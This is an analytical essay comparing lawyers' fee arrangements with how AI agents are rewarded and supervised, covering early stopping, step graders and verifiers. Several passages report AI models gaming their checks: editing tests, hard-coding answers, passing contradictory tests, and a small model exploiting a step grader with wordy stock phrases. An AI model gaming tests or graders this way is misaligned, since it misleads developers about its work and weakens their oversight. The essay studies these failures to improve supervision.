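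Most AI tasks have no opponent, so much of the legal analysis doesn't apply to them. When a lawyer settles, the client receives what the defendant agreed to pay, which depends on what the defendant expected the lawyer to do next. When an agent stops repairing a program, the user gets the program as it is. Insurers offer less to a lawyer who is known for giving up, but an agent's reputation has no effect on how hard a bug is to fix. Ordinary AI tasks therefore have no equivalent of Polinsky and Rubinfeld's reversal, or of the advantage that Bebchuk and Guzman's client gets by holding out. The simple argument that an agent with a share of the gain stops too early is incomplete for lawyers but fits these tasks better. An agent that bargains with a supplier on a company's behalf would be an exception.

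### Why agents leave long tasks unfinished

Agents stop early on long tasks. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models 1,050 tasks in simulated businesses, such as reconciling invoices or rerouting baggage. They measured a task's size by how much text a scripted solution exchanged with its tools. On average, the agents completed 90% of the goals in the smallest tasks and 47% in the largest.

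The researchers then looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. In 2.4% of these runs on the smallest tasks and 54% on the largest, the agent had completed less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of its permitted tool calls left. The unused calls could have helped. In some runs, the agent had failed at least one check by the time it had made as many tool calls as the scripted solution. On the largest tasks, only 5% of these runs had succeeded by that point, but 27% had succeeded by the end of the full allowance, which permitted up to 50% more calls.

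A reward could have taught the models to stop like this. They would give up more often as tasks got longer if training gave every task the same reward and penalised token use, or if it penalised long failures. But Liu and colleagues did not vary how the models were trained, so the pattern has several possible causes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after reading its own earlier ones. Long tasks also exceed the amount of text a model can keep in view. In the business tasks, work that depended on an earlier result passed its first check 84.5% of the time when the result was still in view and 77.2% when it was not. These problems explain why agents fail on long tasks better than they explain why agents stop before using all their calls.

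In a test of computer work such as repairing data-processing software, the more common problem was that agents kept working too long. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 tasks, with 90 minutes for each and partial credit for completed pieces. Of the runs that failed, 79% ran out of time. Those runs had earned an average of only 10% to 35% of the credit, depending on the model. Like a lawyer who bills by the hour, an agent trained with no penalty for using tokens has no reason to abandon a hopeless attempt. But the testers chose the time limit, and some agents may have been making slow progress when it expired. Li and colleagues suggest that agents could save time by going back over less of what they have already explored and by not repeating the same checks.

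In another 19% of the failed runs, the agent stopped on its own. Fourteen of these agents had already earned at least 75% of the credit and apparently believed they had finished. Seven models stopped on the same task with 80% to 87% of the credit and about 20 minutes left. Much of the credit in this test depends on hidden checks, so the agents may have fixed every fault they could see. Because all seven stopped at nearly the same point, something in the task is a more likely cause than the reward any one company used.

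Overconfidence can end a task early even when the reward is well designed. If the agent in the stopping rule thinks its work has a 98% chance of being right, it expects continuing to add at most 0.02 points. It will stop if using 10,000 more tokens would reduce its reward by more than 0.004 points, even if the work actually has only a 60% chance of being right and continuing would add 0.2 points. Giving it a larger share of the result would hardly help. It needs to estimate its chances more accurately, which the rewards for accurate confidence described earlier might teach it to do. *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of agent failures, likewise traces early stopping to superficial checks and partial signs of success. It recommends that developers state explicitly what counts as finished.

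Training can help agents finish more of their work. In *Interlock*, Hao, He and colleagues (2026) built practice tasks that an agent could complete only by keeping its evidence, decisions and actions consistent with one another. Training on them raised two models' pass rates on a separate set of office-automation tasks by 4 to 4.5 percentage points. The improvement is small, and at least some of it came from the new tasks rather than the reward.

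A researcher could find out whether an agent stops because of token charges or overconfidence by asking it, when it stops, how likely its work is to be complete. An agent that wrongly answers 95% has misjudged the work, while one that answers 20% has probably learned that more work isn't worth the token charge, or that a lax grader will accept what it has done. But training may have taught the agent to sound confident whatever the state of its work, so the researcher would also need to train copies of one model with different token charges and graders, and compare how much work each leaves undone.

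## Whether the supervisor can judge the work or only the result

Whether supervisors reward the work or the result, they have to be able to tell good from bad. A client who can't interpret a legal bill pays for useless hours, and a lax grader rewards an agent for unfinished work. The choice between process-based and outcome-based supervision depends most on this ability, because padding, guessing and early stopping all do less damage when the supervisor can recognise them.

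### When employers pay for results

Prendergast (2002) argues in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* that employers pay for work when they know what work should be done, and for results when they don't. In one example, a company runs building projects in Canada and Armenia. It knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions there, watches what the local manager does, and pays a salary with a small bonus. It doesn't know what a manager in Armenia should do, so it leaves the decisions to the manager and ties their pay to the project's profit.

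Economists had expected the opposite. Employees who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing it, so an employer should tie pay less closely to results when luck affects them more. By that reasoning, the company should pay by profit in Canada, where it can measure the manager's performance more precisely.

A legal example, with invented numbers, shows why Prendergast disagrees. A lawyer can argue a case in two ways that take equally long, and only the lawyer knows which is better. A lawyer paid by the hour chooses the way that is more enjoyable, which is the better way half the time. If the two differ in value by $1,000, as they might in a routine case, the client loses $500 on average. If they differ by $20,000, the client loses $10,000 on average. Suppose paying by result costs the client an extra $3,000, perhaps because the lawyer wants compensation for the risk. The client should then pay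 by the hour in the routine case and by result in the $20,000 case.

In the simplest version of Prendergast's model, the value of each option follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Choosing the better of two options is worth σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, more than choosing without regard to value. With three options, the advantage rises to about 0.85σ. Greater uncertainty (a larger σ) and greater complexity (more options) therefore both favour payment by result. When uncertainty is moderate, an employer may do best to rule out the least promising options, let the employee choose among the rest, and still pay for the work rather than the result.

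The evidence from other occupations mostly supports this. Prendergast lists eleven studies of executive pay, of which three found weaker incentives where uncertainty was greater, three found stronger ones and five found no clear link. But all three studies of sharecroppers found that farmers kept more of the crop when returns were less predictable. Franchisees' income depends heavily on their outlets' results, and eight studies found that companies were more likely to franchise outlets that were hard to supervise, such as those far from headquarters.

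People who don't mind risk may choose the riskier crops, which could also explain the farming evidence. None of these studies concerned lawyers, but Choi's account of companies paying by the hour for routine legal work and by other methods for takeovers fits the same pattern.

Prendergast's conclusion can reverse if uncertainty also makes results easier to fake. The manager in Armenia might doctor the accounts to keep a failing project alive, and headquarters might not notice because accounting in Armenia is less standardised. A surgeon whose pay depends on patients' survival may avoid risky patients. Colleagues would probably notice if the operation were a routine appendectomy, but not if it were experimental. If faking becomes easier quickly enough as uncertainty grows, the employer does better to pay for results in familiar settings and for work in unfamiliar ones. Monitoring both work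 and results costs more but may be worthwhile when uncertainty is great enough.

The table below applies the argument to lawyers and AI systems. The examples are inferences, and most real tasks fall between the cells.

| | Supervisor can judge the result | Supervisor can't judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor can judge the work | Law: collecting a debt for a company with its own legal department. AI: a school maths problem with a known answer. | Law: a routine contract review for an expert client, who may never learn of a flaw. AI: a summary of medical studies that a doctor can check step by step. |
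| Supervisor can't judge the work | Law: an injury claim for a client who knows no law but can see the money recovered. AI: a formal proof that a program can check but few people can follow. | Law: a criminal defence for a client who can't tell whether a plea bargain was wise. AI: a thirty-year forecast based on reasoning that nobody can follow. |

A supervisor who can judge both the work and the result can choose the easier check or use both. A supervisor who can judge only one should reward that one. A client who can judge neither has to rely on the lawyer's conscience and licence. An AI developer has no such protection, and needs to find a better way to judge performance on the task before training a model on it.

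The injury claim shows how rough these categories are. The client can see a $6,000 settlement but not the $12,000 that another lawyer might have won. A contingency fee works because more money is better than less, even if the client doesn't know how much was possible.

### Judges who check lawyers' fees

Class actions should be a good test of supervising work, because the judge who sets the fee knows the law and can ask for a record of the hours. But judges also have other cases, and Helland and Klick (2007), in *The Effect of Judicial Expedience on Attorney Fees in Class Actions*, found in two sets of settlements that lawyers received higher fees in busier courts. They argue that judges, who can't earn more by working harder, gain from closing cases quickly, and that refusing a fee request keeps a case open. They add, in their paper on settlement timing, that approving the request is easy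 for the judge, since neither the class members nor the defendant is likely to object.

Weaker scrutiny is a plausible interpretation of the finding, which covers fees but not how carefully judges read the requests. If that interpretation is right, a supervisor's ability to judge work isn't enough when the supervisor has little reason to use it. Even a diligent judge can't easily confirm that lawyers worked the hours they claim or that those hours helped the class.

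Many judges award a percentage of the recovery, then use evidence about the work to check that the fee isn't excessive. They compare it with the lodestar, which is the hours worked times a reasonable rate. Suppose lawyers win $20 million and ask for 25%, or $5 million. If they worked 8,000 hours at a reasonable rate of $400, the lodestar is $3.2 million and the fee is about 1.6 times that. If they worked only 1,000 hours, the fee is 12.5 times the lodestar, and the judge may decide that 25% is too much.

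Eisenberg and Miller's *Attorneys' Fees and Expenses in Class Action Settlements* covers 689 settlements from 1993 to 2008. Courts considered both the percentage and the lodestar in 24% of cases up to 2002 and 43% of later cases. However, the size of the recovery alone explained 92% of the variation in fees, with both measured on a logarithmic scale.

Their regression results also allow a rough estimate of the check's effect. After controlling for the size of the recovery, the risk of the case and whether it was in state court, fees were about 54% higher when judges used only a percentage than when they used only the lodestar, and about 52% higher when they used both. Fees were therefore less than 2% lower with the check than with a percentage alone.

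The check may still be useful. Lawyers may ask for less when they expect it, and judges may use it mainly on requests that already look high. But judges granted 72.5% of requests in full between 2003 and 2008, which suggests that they usually found little to correct.

Baker, Perino and Silver (2015), in *Is the Price Right?*, studied 431 securities class actions that settled between 2007 and 2012. A working paper attached to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Motion for Leave to File Additional Exhibit* (2019) summarises their results. Other things being equal, judges awarded higher fees when the request included a lodestar check. Baker, Perino and Silver suggest that lawyers report their hours when the percentage might otherwise look excessive. They also found that judges cut fees more often in districts with many securities class actions than in districts with few. Experience with a type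 of case may therefore improve scrutiny, even if a heavy caseload weakens it.

The working paper, an earlier version of Choi, Erickson and Pritchard's study comparing lawyers' hours with court logs, reports that courts were more likely to reject or change fee requests in the largest settlements. The three scholars suspect that lawyers prepare for this scrutiny by working more hours than the case needs. In a case against the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, lawyers reported 324,307 hours and received $186.5 million from a $3 billion settlement. The fee works out to about $575 an hour, which looks much less extravagant than the total.

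If their suspicion is right, checking a percentage fee against hours brings back the padding of hours that a percentage fee is supposed to prevent. An AI developer could make the same mistake by using a verifier to check final answers and then trusting long solutions more than short ones. A useful check on the work has to assess the quality of the steps, not just their number.

### How accurately step graders find mistakes

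A program that grades steps has no other cases competing for its time, but it can misjudge the steps. Fan and colleagues compared many graders, including their own judges, on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first mistake in a solution. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so a grader can't do well by approving everything. A grader that correctly judges 80% of flawed solutions and 90% of sound ones scores about 85.

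| Step grader | Grade-school problems | Hardest set | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Small judge trained on final answers | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Model trained on human step labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Model trained on labels derived from outcomes | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |

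All six graders do worse on the hardest problems, where a developer most needs help. The last two started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so much of the gap between them probably comes from their training data. Labels derived from outcomes can be wrong because a model restarted after a mistaken step sometimes still reaches the right answer, which makes the step look correct.

Graders are less reliable on the work of AI agents. The small models that Fan and colleagues tested found an agent's first error in 42% to 44% of cases on average before training, and in 45% to 49% after. The best of them scored 61% on questions that required combining facts from several sources, but 41% on a set of general assistant tasks. Larger models might do better, but no grader can point to a wrong step when the agent's mistake was to leave something out.

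An imperfect grader can still be useful. When a model wrote eight solutions to each problem, choosing the most common answer gave an average accuracy of 67.8% across five sets of maths problems. Letting the best small judge choose raised this to 73.3%, while a judge that always picked a right answer when there was one would have reached 78.1%. The small judge had already reached 72.8% before its extra training, so becoming much better at finding mistakes made it only slightly better at choosing answers.

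Training a model on a grader's scores is a harder test of the grader than using it to choose among finished solutions. The process reward model that Agrawal and colleagues used separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on a standard set of maths problems, but it gave low scores to many correct solutions on a much harder set. They then trained two models on its scores alone and compared them with models trained with a verifier. The averages below cover six sets of maths problems.

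| Model being trained | Rewarded by a verifier | Rewarded by the step grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 24.8% | 10.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 42.0% | 40.9% |

Training against the same step grader ruined the small model but hardly affected the larger one. A grader's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work in training, which also depends on the model it grades. The small model learned to write structured, wordy solutions that repeated certain stock phrases. For example, when it had to compare the area of a small circle with that of a large square, it worked through a neat series of steps but got the wrong answer.

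Agrawal and colleagues also show the step grader's scores rising during training while the verifier's stay flat. This is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it appears, because the graph covers only problems chosen for their difficulty, on which every method stayed close to zero. The low marks an independent grader gave the same model and its loss of accuracy on the easier problems are better evidence.

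### Results that a model can fake

A verifier can be wrong too. In programming, models sometimes exploit this by editing the tests or hard-coding the answers, but how often they do so varies greatly with the task. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its attempts at one large set of software tasks and about 30% of its attempts at a smaller set of AI research tasks. The model could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which may explain much of the difference. A model's beliefs about its grader can also matter, as they did in the 2026 promise test by Højmark and colleagues.

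*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating more directly. It consists of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version built from real software projects. The figure doesn't show how often the model would cheat on ordinary tasks, which it can pass honestly. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, and clearer instructions to stop when the tests were wrong also helped.

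Hidden tests stop a model from copying the expected answers, but they don't help if they are as incomplete as the four date tests in the earlier example. Developers can also penalise a model when its visible reasoning mentions cheating, but this can make the reasoning less informative without improving the model's conduct.

Training a model on problems like those in a test can also make the test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude in several ways to reduce misbehaviour. Training on cases like those in one test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the advice concerned other people's choices and the test concerned the model's own. A developer who looked only at the test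 score would have thought both methods worked.

The separate audits exposed the difference. A court that checks a percentage fee against the lodestar also wants a second opinion, but the hours come from the same lawyers who request the fee. An audit is more useful when the model hasn't trained on it and can't choose the evidence the audit uses.

### Supervisors who fall behind

A supervisor's ability to judge a task can also change as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that public models can now succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

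When a model becomes better than its supervisor at a task, its steps probably become harder to judge before its results do. A reviewer who couldn't have written a program may not see why one of its steps is a mistake, but can still measure how fast the program runs. Such tasks move from the top row of the earlier table to the bottom one, and the case for rewarding results grows stronger. But Prendergast's warning applies here, because such a model may also be better at faking a result.

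Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. If nobody can score the results reliably and reviewers can no longer follow the steps, neither kind of supervision will work well. Better step graders could help, but developers would need a way to check whether those graders were right.

### Measuring both checks under training

For a given task, a developer could largely decide between rewarding steps and rewarding results by measuring how often the step grader and the result check each accept bad work and reject good work. The developer has to measure these error rates after training a model against each of them, because training encourages the model to find bad work that the grader or check will accept.

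In this example with invented numbers, half of the work is good. Before and after training, the result check accepts 95% of good work and the step grader accepts 85%.

| | Bad work accepted before training | Bad work accepted after training | Share of accepted work that is bad, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result check | 5% | 60% | 5%, then 39% |
| Step grader | 15% | 20% | 15%, then 19% |

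Before training, the result check looks much better than the step grader. After training, the model has found a way to make most of its bad work pass the result check, so the step grader is safer. The opposite could happen just as easily, as it did with the small model that Agrawal and colleagues trained.

To get real numbers, a developer could train copies of one model for the same length of time, some with the step grader and some with the result check. Experts who didn't know which copy had produced which work would then examine a sample thoroughly, taking days over each piece if necessary. They would need to include work that the checks had rejected, to learn how much good work the checks discouraged. The developer should repeat the comparison when the model becomes more capable, because a stronger model may exploit a check that a weaker one couldn't.

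Experts can't supply the right answer when the result will take thirty years to appear. A developer could still plant known mistakes in otherwise sound work and count how many the step grader misses. That would give only a minimum estimate of the danger, because a model in training may discover mistakes harder to see than any the developer planted.
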